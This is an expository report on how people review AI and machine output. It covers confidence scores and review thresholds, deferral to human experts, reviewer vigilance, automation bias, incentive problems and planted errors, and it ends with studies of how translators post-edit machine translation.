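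This adjustment cannot help if the scores fail to separate right answers from wrong ones. If a system gave every answer a score of 81 percent and was right 81 percent of the time, it would be perfectly calibrated, but nobody could use its scores to decide what to check. Something similar happened when Alves and Vermeersch asked the language model to state its own confidence. It used only eight values across all the questions. The average gap was 7 points, much smaller than for the classifier before adjustment. But no threshold on these values gave even 90 percent accuracy, so they could not be used to automate any of the work, whereas the classifier's scores could be used to automate most of it.

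That model was small, but stronger models also have calibration problems. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and Bien, 2026) found that models were most overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. A threshold that an operator sets using easy cases may therefore let through too many errors on hard ones.

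A model's stated confidence can be somewhat informative even on very hard problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra estimate its chances on open conjectures in geometric analysis and then attempt 87 of them. A randomly chosen success had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure about 71 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The estimates are useful for deciding which attempts to read first, but too weak to justify leaving many unread.

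### Thresholds chosen with hindsight

Suppose an operator tests a system on 100 items with known answers, and the highest-scoring error scores 0.91. The operator sets the threshold at 0.92, which would have let none of the test errors through. But the operator chose it after seeing those errors, and the next 100 items may include one that scores 0.94. Keeping errors out of new work usually takes a higher threshold, and so more review, than the test items required.

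A fair test sets the threshold on one group of items and measures the results on another. When Alves and Vermeersch did this, the classifier that used the model's internal activity still met its targets. The threshold for a weaker classifier, which used only the text, was meant to make automated answers 97 percent accurate. They were 94.2 percent accurate on new items, so the error rate was nearly double the intended 3 percent. Lonkar adds that operators must not relax the threshold after seeing the test errors.

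*Perception, Layout, and Validation* (2026) describes a stricter method for invoice fields. The operator chooses a maximum error rate and a confidence level, such as 95 percent. A statistical test then finds a threshold that keeps the error rate among accepted fields below the maximum, at the chosen confidence level. The guarantee holds only if later invoices resemble the ones used to set the threshold.

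The use of hindsight can be less obvious. *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (2025) reports that 76 percent of a language model's checks on application fields needed no human, because they were either right or wrong in an obvious way. The evaluators could sort the checks this way because they had already examined them. In daily use, a system would have to identify that 76 percent before anyone looked.

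Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, measured how much review remains when the threshold has to work on new cases. The study covered six kinds of document work in regulated finance, including extracting fund terms, screening names against a list and reconciling account balances. Models from four families did each job in three setups, three times over, producing 5,093 scored elements. In the first setup, a model only did the task. In the second, it also cited its source and stated its confidence for each element. In the third, it then checked its own output against the source and corrected it. Ahuja set thresholds on half the cases, aiming to leave errors in no more than 1 percent of elements, and applied them to the other half.

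| Setup | Review share with hindsight | Review share on new cases | Error limit held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 37.5% | 100% | 20 of 20 |
| Citations and confidence | 40% | 49% | 17 of 20 |
| With self-checking | 47% | 44% | 16 of 20 |

Without a confidence signal, reviewers had no basis for choosing what to skip, so Ahuja counted every output as needing review. Asking for citations and stated confidence halved the share of outputs that needed review. Self-checking reduced it by another five percentage points but nearly doubled the running time, from about 12 seconds to 22. Self-checking also stayed within the error limit less often, but the difference was only one configuration in 20 and could easily be chance.

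Ahuja says that hindsight understates the review share by a factor of about 2.7, but that figure comes from the plain setup, where the main problem was the lack of any score. The rise from 40 to 49 percent in the second setup is a better measure of how much hindsight understates the share. With self-checking, the share on new cases was lower than the hindsight figure, which should be the minimum. This can happen when a threshold lets through more errors than the limit allows, as it did in 4 of the 20 configurations.

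The plain setup's 100 percent review rate is also stricter than necessary. Every model extracted all the fixed fields correctly in every setup, so for a task like that, an operator could audit a random sample and then stop reviewing, even without confidence scores.

The study is small and has a single author, who found one wrong answer key. Four of the six workflows used synthetic documents, which are cleaner than real ones. When models summarized real filings, their stated confidence was hardly better than chance at separating right statements from wrong ones. The review share on real documents could therefore be well above 49 percent.

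### Sending work to whoever is likelier to be right

Chow's rule considers only how likely the machine is to be right, and treats the person as equally reliable on every item. Learning to defer is a group of methods that estimate both. Madras and colleagues introduced the idea in 2018, according to *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025). Such a system asks a person when the expected reduction in loss is greater than the fee, as *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) puts the condition. If the person's answer has a probability h of being right, the machine's has a probability p, an error costs L and asking costs c, the system should ask when

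(h − p)L > c

If an error costs $40 and a human check costs $0.50, the check covers its cost only if the person is at least 1.25 percentage points more likely than the system to be right.

For example, suppose that a machine gives its readings of two addresses a confidence of 70 percent each. Rain has smeared the first so badly that a clerk would read it correctly only 60 percent of the time. The second has the house number on the wrong line, but a clerk would read it correctly 99 percent of the time. A confidence threshold would treat the two alike, but a system that had learned to defer would send the clerk only the second.

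To learn which outputs to send to a person, the system needs examples of people's answers as well as the correct ones. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, describe how to train the model and the routing together. The training can give less weight to examples that the expert gets right, so that the model becomes most useful on those the expert gets wrong.

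Collecting those examples is hard once the system is in use, because it receives a person's answers only for the items it sends them. If it stops sending smeared addresses to clerks, it will have no data to show that they have become better at reading them. Staff also change, so older examples may no longer apply. When there are several experts to choose from, a few may be the best choice for most items, which makes it harder to learn when to use the others. *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (2026) addresses this problem.

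### Where routing fails

A system that sends its least confident outputs to a person misses errors that come with high confidence scores. Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, gave three language models about 6,100 questions on company filings and counted an answer as confident if the model repeated it in all eight further attempts. Between 15 and 23 percent of these confident answers were wrong, depending on the model. Wang then simulated reviewers who could check a fifth of all answers, starting with the least certain. With scores based on the models' outputs, the reviewers would have caught 7 to 25 percent of the confident errors, compared with about 20 percent if they had picked answers at random.

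Classifiers that used the models' internal activity did better, catching 26 to 40 percent. But they performed much worse on a different set of financial questions, and they require access to the model's internals, which companies that rent a model usually don't have. All three models had only 8 or 9 billion parameters, so the figures may not apply to the best current models.

A safe threshold can become unsafe when the inputs change. Alves and Vermeersch applied their classifier to six sets of questions not used in its training. With the threshold fixed at 0.5, the accuracy of automated answers fell from 95 to 88 percent, so the error rate more than doubled. Even with the best new threshold, the system could automate only 21 percent of answers at 95 percent accuracy, down from 62 percent. Part of the drop occurred because the language model itself was less accurate on the new questions. An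 operator who reviewed only low-scoring items could miss such a change, so Alves and Vermeersch recommend that people also check some high-scoring ones.

A threshold can also send staff more items than they can review. In the made-up example, a threshold of 0.95 sends them 300 items. If they have time for only 200, the operator could release, without review, 100 of the items that scored 0.80. About 20 of those would be wrong, and the error rate among unreviewed items would rise from 2.1 to 4.4 percent. Lonkar's method avoids this by requiring a threshold that sends staff no more than the share of items they can handle.

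*Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that when people cannot review everything in the queue, the order should depend on how likely each output is to be wrong, how much harm an error would do, whether the reviewer can do anything about it and how long the check takes. The outputs most likely to be wrong would therefore not always come first. In the paper's test, with capacity to review 20 percent of outputs, this ordering did about as well on the main measure as ranking by risk of error alone. It did better on a second measure, but that result depended on assumptions about which kinds of error people can act on.

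When queues grow long, the Postal Service adds hours and sorts some letters by hand. During the 2015 holiday season, many keyers worked 12 hours a day, six days a week, for almost a month, and managers asked for volunteers for 16-hour shifts. Letters that keyers don't get to in time drop into a bin for hand sorting, according to Upworthy's *When the mail carrier can't read your handwriting*. Hand sorting delays the mail, but it avoids sending letters to addresses the machine has only guessed.

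## How well people catch the machine's errors

Sending a doubtful item to a reviewer removes an error only if the reviewer notices it. Most of the cost examples above assume that reviewers catch 90 percent of errors. Actual catch rates depend on how long reviewers have been working, how rare the errors are, what the machine has suggested and how much time they have for each item.

### Long watches

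In 1943 the British air force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its radar operators were missing German submarines. Mackworth imitated their work with a clock hand that moved in regular steps and occasionally made a double jump, which observers had to report. During a two-hour watch, observers noticed a steeply falling share of the double jumps in the first 30 minutes, and the share fell more slowly after that, as Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) recount in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*.

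Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. In Mackworth's experiments, a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance reduced or eliminated it, but urging observers to concentrate had no effect, according to Klein and Feltmate's *The vigilance decrement* (2025). Researchers still disagree about whether people on a long watch see less, become more reluctant to report what they see, or stop looking.

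Many people who review AI output set their own pace, which seems to matter a lot; Mackworth's observers couldn't slow the clock down. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, analyzed the work of 360 specialists who read mammograms from about 1.07 million women in England and chose their own speed and breaks. The share of cancers they caught did not fall over the course of 200 consecutive cases. They sped up from 74 to 55 seconds per woman, and the share of women they recalled for further tests dropped from 4.7 to 3.2 percent, mostly because they raised fewer false alarms. A Norwegian study of 610,104 women did find that cancer detection fell slightly, by 0.2 per 1,000 women over the first 100 cases. At airports, baggage screeners who worked for up to an hour with optional breaks found as many test weapons as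 colleagues who worked for 20 minutes.

Very long shifts seem to lead to more errors. *Fatigue in radiology* describes a study of ten trainee radiologists working shifts of more than ten hours. Major discrepancies between their first reading and the final one affected 2 percent of images in the last two hours of a shift and 1 percent earlier. An analysis of 2.9 million radiology examinations also linked longer shifts and heavier workloads to more major discrepancies. On this evidence, the 12-hour holiday shifts of the Postal Service's keyers are more worrying than an hour without a break.

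### Rare errors

People also miss more targets when the targets are rare, even when they can look at each image for as long as they like. In 2005 Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search simulated baggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7 percent of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did, as *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports. Trained radiologists and airport security officers show the same effect, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026).

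One explanation is that people who rarely find anything give up each search sooner and want stronger evidence before they report a target. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attributed most of the misses to mind wandering, after an experiment in which 60 people searched for targets that appeared in 10 or 50 percent of trials.

For someone reviewing AI output, the targets are the AI's errors, so a better AI makes them rarer. Suppose that reviewers missed AI errors at the rates Wolfe's volunteers missed their targets. If the AI's error rate fell from 50 to 1 percent, the share of items with an escaped error would fall from 3.5 to 0.3 percent. The AI would make 50 times fewer errors, but only about 12 times fewer would get past the reviewer. The finished work would still improve, just by less than the AI did. (The volunteers were not checking AI output, so the figures only illustrate the effect.)

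### The pull of a suggestion

Searchers in those experiments saw only the image. A reviewer usually sees the machine's answer as well, and a wrong answer can change what the reviewer concludes. In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with a suggested rating for each. The radiologists believed that the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten were all correct, to establish trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on medical reasoning, gives the results:

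| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. The table compares right suggestions with wrong ones, so part of the gap may exist because right suggestions helped. Real products may also give different results, since few hospitals would buy one that was wrong 30 percent of the time.

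A more recent experiment, reported in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), did compare readings with and without suggestions. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans twice, once with the AI's markings. When the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel), inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both times. The numbers are small, but both experiments suggest that expertise at least partly protects people from bad suggestions.

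Trust can also grow with use. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, tracked nearly 400 radiologists in a hospital system that was introducing software to detect blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30 percent of the clots the AI flagged at first, but only 12 percent by the second year. Some still rejected half, while others accepted nearly all of them. They may have learned when the software was right, or they may have stopped checking as carefully, and the rates of agreement don't show which. Patient mortality did not change, even though each radiologist's monthly caseload nearly doubled.

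### Trusting the machine in the wrong places

An experiment with 227 professional radiologists suggests that too much trust in the machine is not the only problem, because doctors who resist it don't necessarily do well either. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) gave the radiologists chest X-rays to diagnose, varying whether they also saw the patient's clinical history, an AI's estimate of how likely each condition was, both or neither. The researchers judged every answer against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

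The AI, which dates from 2019, was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. When they saw its estimates, their answers moved closer to the AI's but were no more accurate on average, and the radiologists took about 4 percent longer. Their accuracy rose when the AI's estimate showed high confidence that a condition was absent and fell when the estimate was uncertain.

Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's estimate too little weight compared with their own opinion, and they treated the two as independent, although both came largely from the same X-ray. A radiologist who sees a faint shadow and learns that the AI has flagged something too may count the same shadow twice. Someone who combined the two sources correctly would have been more accurate than 86 percent of the radiologists. Given these mistakes, the best arrangement was to assign most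 cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone.

Radiologists in both this experiment and the mammogram experiment moved toward the machine's answer, including on cases where it was no help. These results can be consistent with the mammogram finding that radiologists followed the machine too readily, because a reviewer can trust the AI too little on average and still accept too many of its errors.

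### Less time for each item

People find fewer errors when they have less time to look, as Lijo's search model predicts, and some jobs allow very little time. Airport screeners typically look at an X-ray image for three to five seconds, according to *Traditional Visual Search vs. X-Ray Image Inspection in Students and Professionals*.

Patent examiners get fewer hours for each application after a promotion. They then search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid, according to research cited in *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito 2026). The English mammogram readers also spent less time on each case as they went on, without missing more cancers, but they had chosen to speed up, so a manager who sets a quota can't assume the same result.

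AI can create this pressure by producing work faster than people can check it. Naito points out that reviewers can check every item fully only if the number of items multiplied by the time each needs does not exceed the hours they have. Otherwise, some items go unreviewed or each gets less time. If the workload grows by 30 percent a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays the problem by only 2.6 years.

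### People with AI against AI alone

Given these weaknesses, a reviewer may not improve on the machine at all. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare results across tasks, the researchers expressed each difference in performance in standard deviations, a measure known as Hedges' g.

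People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.23. Where people were better than the AI, the combination did better than either, beating people alone by 0.46. Where the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse by 0.54.

One set of experiments illustrates the difference. Its designers used the same kind of interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

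| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

In every 100 hotel reviews, the AI got 27 wrong and people who could see its answers got 31 wrong, so they introduced four more errors than they corrected. In every 100 bird images, the AI also got 27 wrong, but people who could see its answers got only 10 wrong, so they must have corrected at least 17 of its errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when to overrule the AI.

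The older experiments mostly used AI built for a single task. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covered 420 newer papers on generative AI, which produces text or images, and found much the same pattern. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 measured effects, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked 30 papers at each stage.

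In most of these experiments a person made the final decision on every item, so they are a poor test of systems that send people only uncertain cases, which can do better. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, had online participants judge whether statements were true, with help from GPT-4o. The best arrangement accepted the AI's answer when it was confident and gave people the rest, and this was more accurate than using the AI for everything. Nearly all the benefit came from dividing up the work, since showing people the AI's estimate on the remaining cases added almost nothing.

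The researchers then estimated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. The best arrangement still sent a substantial, though much smaller, share of statements to people, and it was barely more accurate than the AI alone. The participants were ordinary internet users, so the study provides little evidence about professional fact-checkers.

### One error in 1,000 items

Suppose an AI makes one error in 1,000 items, and a reviewer checks one item a minute for seven hours a day. The reviewer will see 420 items a day and encounter an error about every two and a half working days. In a year of 220 working days, the reviewer will check 92,400 items containing about 92 errors.

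| Reviewer | Errors that escape in a year | Accuracy of finished work |
|---|---|---|
| Catches 90% | 9 | 99.99% |
| Catches 70% | 28 | 99.97% |
| Approves everything unread | 92 | 99.90% |

These differences between reviewers are hard to detect with spot checks. A supervisor who carefully rechecked 50 items from the reviewer who reads nothing would find no errors 95 percent of the time. A reviewer's own mistakes also matter more when the AI makes so few. Someone who wrongly changes one correct item in 1,000 adds about 92 errors a year, as many as the AI made.

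Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton School, argue that keeping a human reviewer alert becomes more expensive as the AI improves. Checking takes effort that an employer usually can't see. If the employer pays for accurate results and the AI is rarely wrong, a reviewer who approves everything will earn almost as much as one who checks. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative summarizes their argument in *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*.

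Suppose that each check takes effort the reviewer values at 50 cents and catches 90 percent of errors, and that the employer pays a bonus for every item that turns out right. When the AI errs once in ten items, checking raises the chance of a right result by 9 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $0.50/0.09, or $5.56, to make checking worthwhile. When the AI errs once in 1,000 items, checking raises that chance by only 0.09 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $556. The employer would owe it on nearly every item, since most are right without checking, and the reviewer would earn more than $230,000 a day.

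No employer would pay that. According to the Wharton summary, firms may instead delay adopting the AI, accept its occasional failures or prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove that under any rule that bases pay only on whether finished items are right, the necessary payment grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero.

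The proof does not include pay for each correction. By the same arithmetic, a bounty of $556 for each AI error the reviewer fixes would cost the employer only 50 cents per item on average. The reviewer's income would also be very irregular, with one payment every two or three days.

The argument assumes that reviewers weigh only money against effort, but many professionals evidently work harder than that would predict. In the English mammogram study, screening found 8,761 cancers, and another 2,046 were found through symptoms within three years. Readers therefore caught about four in five, although only one woman in 100 had cancer. There is also some evidence of slacking. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua studied recruiters who screened résumés with AI of different quality. Those with the better AI spent less time on each résumé and followed its recommendations blindly,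 while those with the worse AI stayed more alert, as Collins recounts in *Human-AI collaboration*. The fact-checkers who used GPT-4o also made less effort when it was confident, though this reduced their accuracy only slightly.

### Planted errors

Airports use software to project prerecorded images of guns, knives and bombs onto the X-rays of passengers' bags, and screeners learn at once whether they spotted the fake threat. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, this makes targets less rare, provides feedback that real threats almost never do, and lets managers measure how well screeners are doing.

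Yin and colleagues apply the same idea to AI output. The employer plants a wrong answer in a small share of items and pays the reviewer a bonus for each one corrected. In the example above, if 2 percent of items carried a planted error, a bonus of about $28 would make checking worthwhile. The average cost would be 50 cents per item, however accurate the AI became. The reviewer would also encounter about eight errors a day instead of one every few days.

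Planted errors make the catch rate measurable too. After 12 days the reviewer would have seen about 100 of them. If the reviewer caught 90, their true catch rate would probably be between 83 and 94 percent. A whole year's work contains only 92 real errors, and nobody knows which items they are.

This measurement is useful only if planted errors resemble real ones. A reviewer who learns to recognize the fakes can collect the bonuses and ignore everything else. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing mistakes that the AI has made before, which are realistic but take time to gather. The employer must also keep planted errors from reaching customers.

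It is less certain that planted items help people find real targets. Wolfe's team tried seven ways to reduce misses of rare targets, including having two people search together and forcing people to slow down. Only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and it also produced more false alarms, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that inserting test cases did not catch more targets than having two people screen each image. Larger rewards for rare targets helped people find them in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023), but rarity had a stronger effect than reward when the two conflicted. Planted errors are therefore easier to justify as a way to measure and reward reviewers than as a cure for inattention.

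### Showing the source, and judging first

People should find errors faster when they can see the source beside the output, but the closest large body of evidence is about explanations of how the AI reached its answer. Such explanations help less because a wrong answer can come with a convincing explanation.

In the 2024 meta-analysis, explanations made no significant difference. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the same experiments in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 decisions, and participants never learned whether they had been right. When people received explanations but no feedback, they and the AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When people received both, the pair did 0.30 better, though the uncertainty interval includes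 zero. No experiment varied only the feedback, so other differences between the studies may explain the result. Still, people plausibly need to see outcomes before they can learn which explanations to believe. Translators get related help from software that highlights likely errors.

Another remedy is to have reviewers commit to an answer before they see the machine's, so that a wrong suggestion doesn't shape their first look. There is good evidence that independent judgments are useful. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases. Combining answers from people and AI systems gave more accurate diagnoses than either alone, because the two made different errors.

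That method pools separate answers, whereas a reviewer who judges first can usually revise the answer afterward. In the chest X-ray experiment, 35 of the radiologists always assessed a case first without the AI and then with it. The researchers found no sign that the order affected diagnostic quality, although they had not designed the experiment to test this remedy. Judging first also means doing the whole task by hand. It can make sense where a mistake would be very serious, but it loses most of the time the AI was supposed to save.

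### What the reviewer knows and the machine doesn't

The case for keeping reviewers is strongest when they have information the machine lacks. In the chest X-ray experiment, the AI received only the image. Giving radiologists the patient's clinical history, including vital signs, laboratory results and the reason for the scan, brought their answers 4 percent closer to the specialists' opinion. Showing them the AI's estimates produced no such gain. The radiologists' own assessments also helped predict the right diagnosis among patients with similar AI scores.

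Checking different evidence can therefore reveal errors that a second look at the same image would miss. For example, an accounts clerk who remembers agreeing a price with the supplier can catch an error that rereading the invoice would not reveal. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024) proposes a way to find where such knowledge helps, by searching for groups of cases in which human judgment adds to what a set of algorithms can predict. An employer could then reserve people's time for those cases.

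This advantage can shrink, because software can read clinical histories too. The chest X-ray AI lacked them because privacy rules and practical obstacles made them hard to obtain for training. Once a system has the patient's notes, a radiologist can improve on its answer only by knowing something else, such as what the patient said that morning.

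## Translation, where a person corrects the machine's draft

In May 1977 a computer at the Canadian Meteorological Center, near Montreal, began translating weather forecasts from English into French. Most sentences went out without a translator reading them. Kittredge (1981) described the program, METEO, as the first that could turn large quantities of unedited text into translations that normally needed no revision.

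METEO had a dictionary and a grammar made for forecasts. If a sentence contained an unknown word, could be read in two ways or didn't fit the grammar, the program rejected the whole sentence without offering a draft, and a translator translated it from scratch, as Thouin (1982) explains in *The METEO System*. METEO could decide which sentences to reject without a confidence score because it either had a complete analysis of a sentence or it didn't. The government's weather translators were responsible for 18,000 words a day. About 11,000 of those went to METEO, which translated roughly 80 percent of them, or about half of the daily total.

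The translators could not reread the sentences that METEO had accepted, which Thouin thought unwise. But the program let the French service cover the whole country with no extra staff, and it took over work that people disliked. Before METEO, few translators lasted more than six months in the weather unit. By 1981, all but one had been there for at least two or three years.

Ten years later METEO was translating 45,000 words a day at an average of half a cent a word. The law required human revision, but revisers changed less than 4 percent of the output, according to the system's developer, John Chandioux, in *The MT User Experience* (Vasconcellos, Scott and colleagues, 1991).

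Weather forecasts suited this treatment because they are so repetitive. Langlais, Leplus and colleagues (2005), in *From the Real World to Real Words*, collected more than four million sentences from two years of Canadian bulletins and found a vocabulary of only about 10,000 words. In a separate sample, 83 percent of the sentences matched one in the main collection word for word. Few other kinds of text are this repetitive. Chandioux named general-purpose texts and legal documents as the hardest to automate.

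### Why checking takes so long

Modern translation software produces a fluent draft of almost any sentence, even when the translation is wrong. Because it doesn't reject sentences it can't translate correctly, an agency that wants a reliable text usually pays someone to review the whole draft.

The post-editor works in a program that shows the source and the draft together, one segment at a time. If the agency has translated the same sentence before, the program can fill in the earlier version. For every other segment, the post-editor reads the source, reads the draft, compares them, and then corrects the draft or retypes it. At many agencies a second linguist, the reviser, goes through the result. ISO's standards name this second reading as a key step for human translation but not for post-editing, as Terribile (2023) notes in *Is post-editing really faster than human translation?*

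The checker needs the source text to check the draft. If a leaflet tells patients to take a tablet after meals and the draft tells them in perfect Spanish to take it before meals, nothing in the Spanish would reveal the mistake. The checker therefore has to understand the original, know the right terms and judge the wording, which is much of a translator's work. A good draft mainly saves the time spent composing and typing.

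Zouhar, Tamchyna and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance*, measured how much time that is. They gave 15 professionals 99 passages from English news stories, a lease, an audit and technical documentation to put into Czech. Some passages came with a draft from one of 13 machine translation systems, some with a finished human translation and some with no draft. The professionals knew that a draft might be human or machine-made, but not which.

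| What the translator received | Seconds per word |
|---|---|
| A finished human translation | 3.2 |
| Drafts from the fastest system to edit | 4.1 |
| No draft | 6.0 |
| Drafts from the slowest system to edit | 8.3 |

The professional translators took 53 percent as long to go over a finished human translation as to translate from scratch. Some of that time went on typing, because they changed parts of the translation anyway. Even a machine draft of that quality would therefore have made them only about 1.9 times as fast. With the actual machine drafts, they took 5.8 seconds per word on average, hardly less than with no draft, and six of the 13 systems slowed them down.

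Drafts from the systems that scored best on BLEU, a standard measure of how closely a draft matches a human translation, were not reliably the fastest to edit. Editing took 5.1 seconds per word for drafts from the lowest-scoring system and 8.0 for drafts from one of the highest-scoring. Different people edited different systems' drafts, so some of this gap is probably because some translators work faster than others.

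The extra time may also have improved the result. Another 17 professionals revised the translations and rated the errors they found, from 0 for a neutral remark to 3 for a critical error. Drafts from the system that took 8.0 seconds had the lowest average error score after post-editing, 0.28 per sentence. Translations made from scratch scored 0.61, and that system's unedited drafts scored 0.83.

Revision took another 3.4 seconds per word on average. Revisers spent 4.0 seconds per word on the unedited drafts, so skipping the post-editor would have saved a lot of time. But nobody checked the text after revision, so the experiment did not measure how many errors would have remained without post-editing.

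### Ninety million words at one agency

Real jobs show larger savings than this experiment. Terribile analyzed records from TranslateMedia, a translation company, covering 90 million words, 879 linguists and 11 language pairs from January 2019 to mid-2021. The linguists translated about 66 million words without machine drafts and post-edited about 24 million, most of it marketing copy. Both services aimed for publishable quality and included revision by a second person.

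Post-editors completed 66 percent more words per hour on average, which means 40 percent less time per word. Post-editing was 130 percent faster from English to French but 7 percent slower from English to Swedish. The table gives job speeds, excluding the slowest and fastest quarters.

| Language pair | Words per hour from scratch | Words per hour post-editing |
|---|---|---|
| English to French | 320–680 | 800–1,610 |
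| French to English | 270–710 | 740–1,150 |
| English to Spanish | 350–890 | 650–1,470 |
| English to Italian | 290–720 | 500–1,420 |
| English to German | 310–750 | 480–1,310 |
| English to Dutch | 440–1,010 | 680–1,740 |
| English to Danish | 530–1,420 | 810–1,800 |
| English to Portuguese | 330–710 | 390–750 |
| English to Finnish | 470–910 | 490–980 |
| English to Polish | 270–870 | 290–860 |
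| English to Swedish | 780–2,080 | 550–2,070 |
| All pairs | 330–820 | 530–1,440 |

For Portuguese, Finnish, Polish and Swedish, the two ranges are almost the same. Post-editing into Polish looked 18 percent faster on average, but that average included a few implausible records. In one, a linguist had apparently post-edited 9,721 words in an hour, close to the fastest anyone could read both texts. Without the 11 percent of jobs that were statistical outliers, post-editors averaged 520 words an hour, compared with 544 for people translating from scratch.

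The 66 percent figure probably overstates what machine drafts would save on an average text. The agency's managers chose which jobs to post-edit, partly by how well they expected the machine to do, and those texts tended to be well structured and repetitive. The timer also stopped whenever a linguist was inactive in the program for more than two minutes, so it missed long searches for a term. In the Czech experiment, nobody selected texts to suit the machine, which may be one reason the drafts helped so little.

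Revision was also 38 percent faster after post-editing, although the agency asked for the same standard and paid the same rate. Terribile suggests that the post-edited texts may have been easier or better, or that revisers may have taken less care over them. The records don't show which of these explains the difference.

Software can count corrections automatically, but in Terribile's data the number of corrections was only moderately linked to how long post-editing took. Of two jobs picked at random, the one with more changes to the machine's text was slower about 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Counting changes to reused human translations as well lowered the figure to about 60 percent. A translator can spend five minutes confirming that a difficult sentence is right and change nothing. Some agencies nevertheless base pay on the amount of editing, which Terribile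 calls unfair to translators and an incentive to edit too much.

### Drafts from language models

Both of those studies used neural translation systems from 2021 or earlier. Language models have since improved the drafts, but the effect on working time varies a lot between models.

In *Extending CREAMT* (Castaldo, Castilho and colleagues, 2025), four professional literary translators worked on passages from Margaret Atwood's novel *Oryx and Crake*, which has many invented words. Each translated one passage into Italian from scratch and post-edited machine drafts of three others, each produced by a different model. The table gives the four translators' combined time and the number of edits as a share of the words in the final text.

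| Draft | Minutes | Edits per 100 words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 64 | 54 |
| A small model trained on novels | 87 | 71 |
| None | 116 | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 120 | 52 |

The translators worked 1.8 times as fast with GPT-4 drafts as without a draft, while drafts from GPT-3.5, an earlier model from the same company, saved no time. Yet the GPT-3.5 drafts needed slightly fewer edits, so the number of edits was again a poor guide to how long the work took. The final texts from GPT-4 drafts scored about the same for creativity as the human translations.

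This was a small test, and newer models have replaced all three. The translators could also read the texts before timing began, so the recorded times may leave out part of the checking. If so, the speed-up from GPT-4 was probably smaller than measured, because reading makes up a larger share of the work when the draft is good.

### Marking the likely errors

If checking is slow because people have to read everything, software might speed it up by showing them where to look. Two recent trials tested this with professional translators. In both, researchers also planted serious errors in the drafts, such as a reversed negation, to see how many the translators fixed.

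The larger study, *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), involved 42 professionals. In its main part, 24 of them corrected machine translations of medical abstracts and social media posts from English into Italian or Dutch. The drafts came from a translation system, not a general-purpose language model. One group saw no highlights of possible errors. A second saw highlights from a program trained on errors that people had marked in earlier translations, and a third saw highlights based on the translation model's own uncertainty. The last group saw highlights on the words that at least two of three other professionals had changed, which imitated a very good error detector.

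None of the highlights made translators consistently faster, even those based on other professionals' edits. Most translators given highlights were slower with them on the medical texts and faster on the social media posts. Sarti and colleagues suggest that translators stop to check a highlighted medical term but can quickly fix a clumsy phrase in a post. But translators with highlights corrected 16 to 20 percent more of the planted errors.

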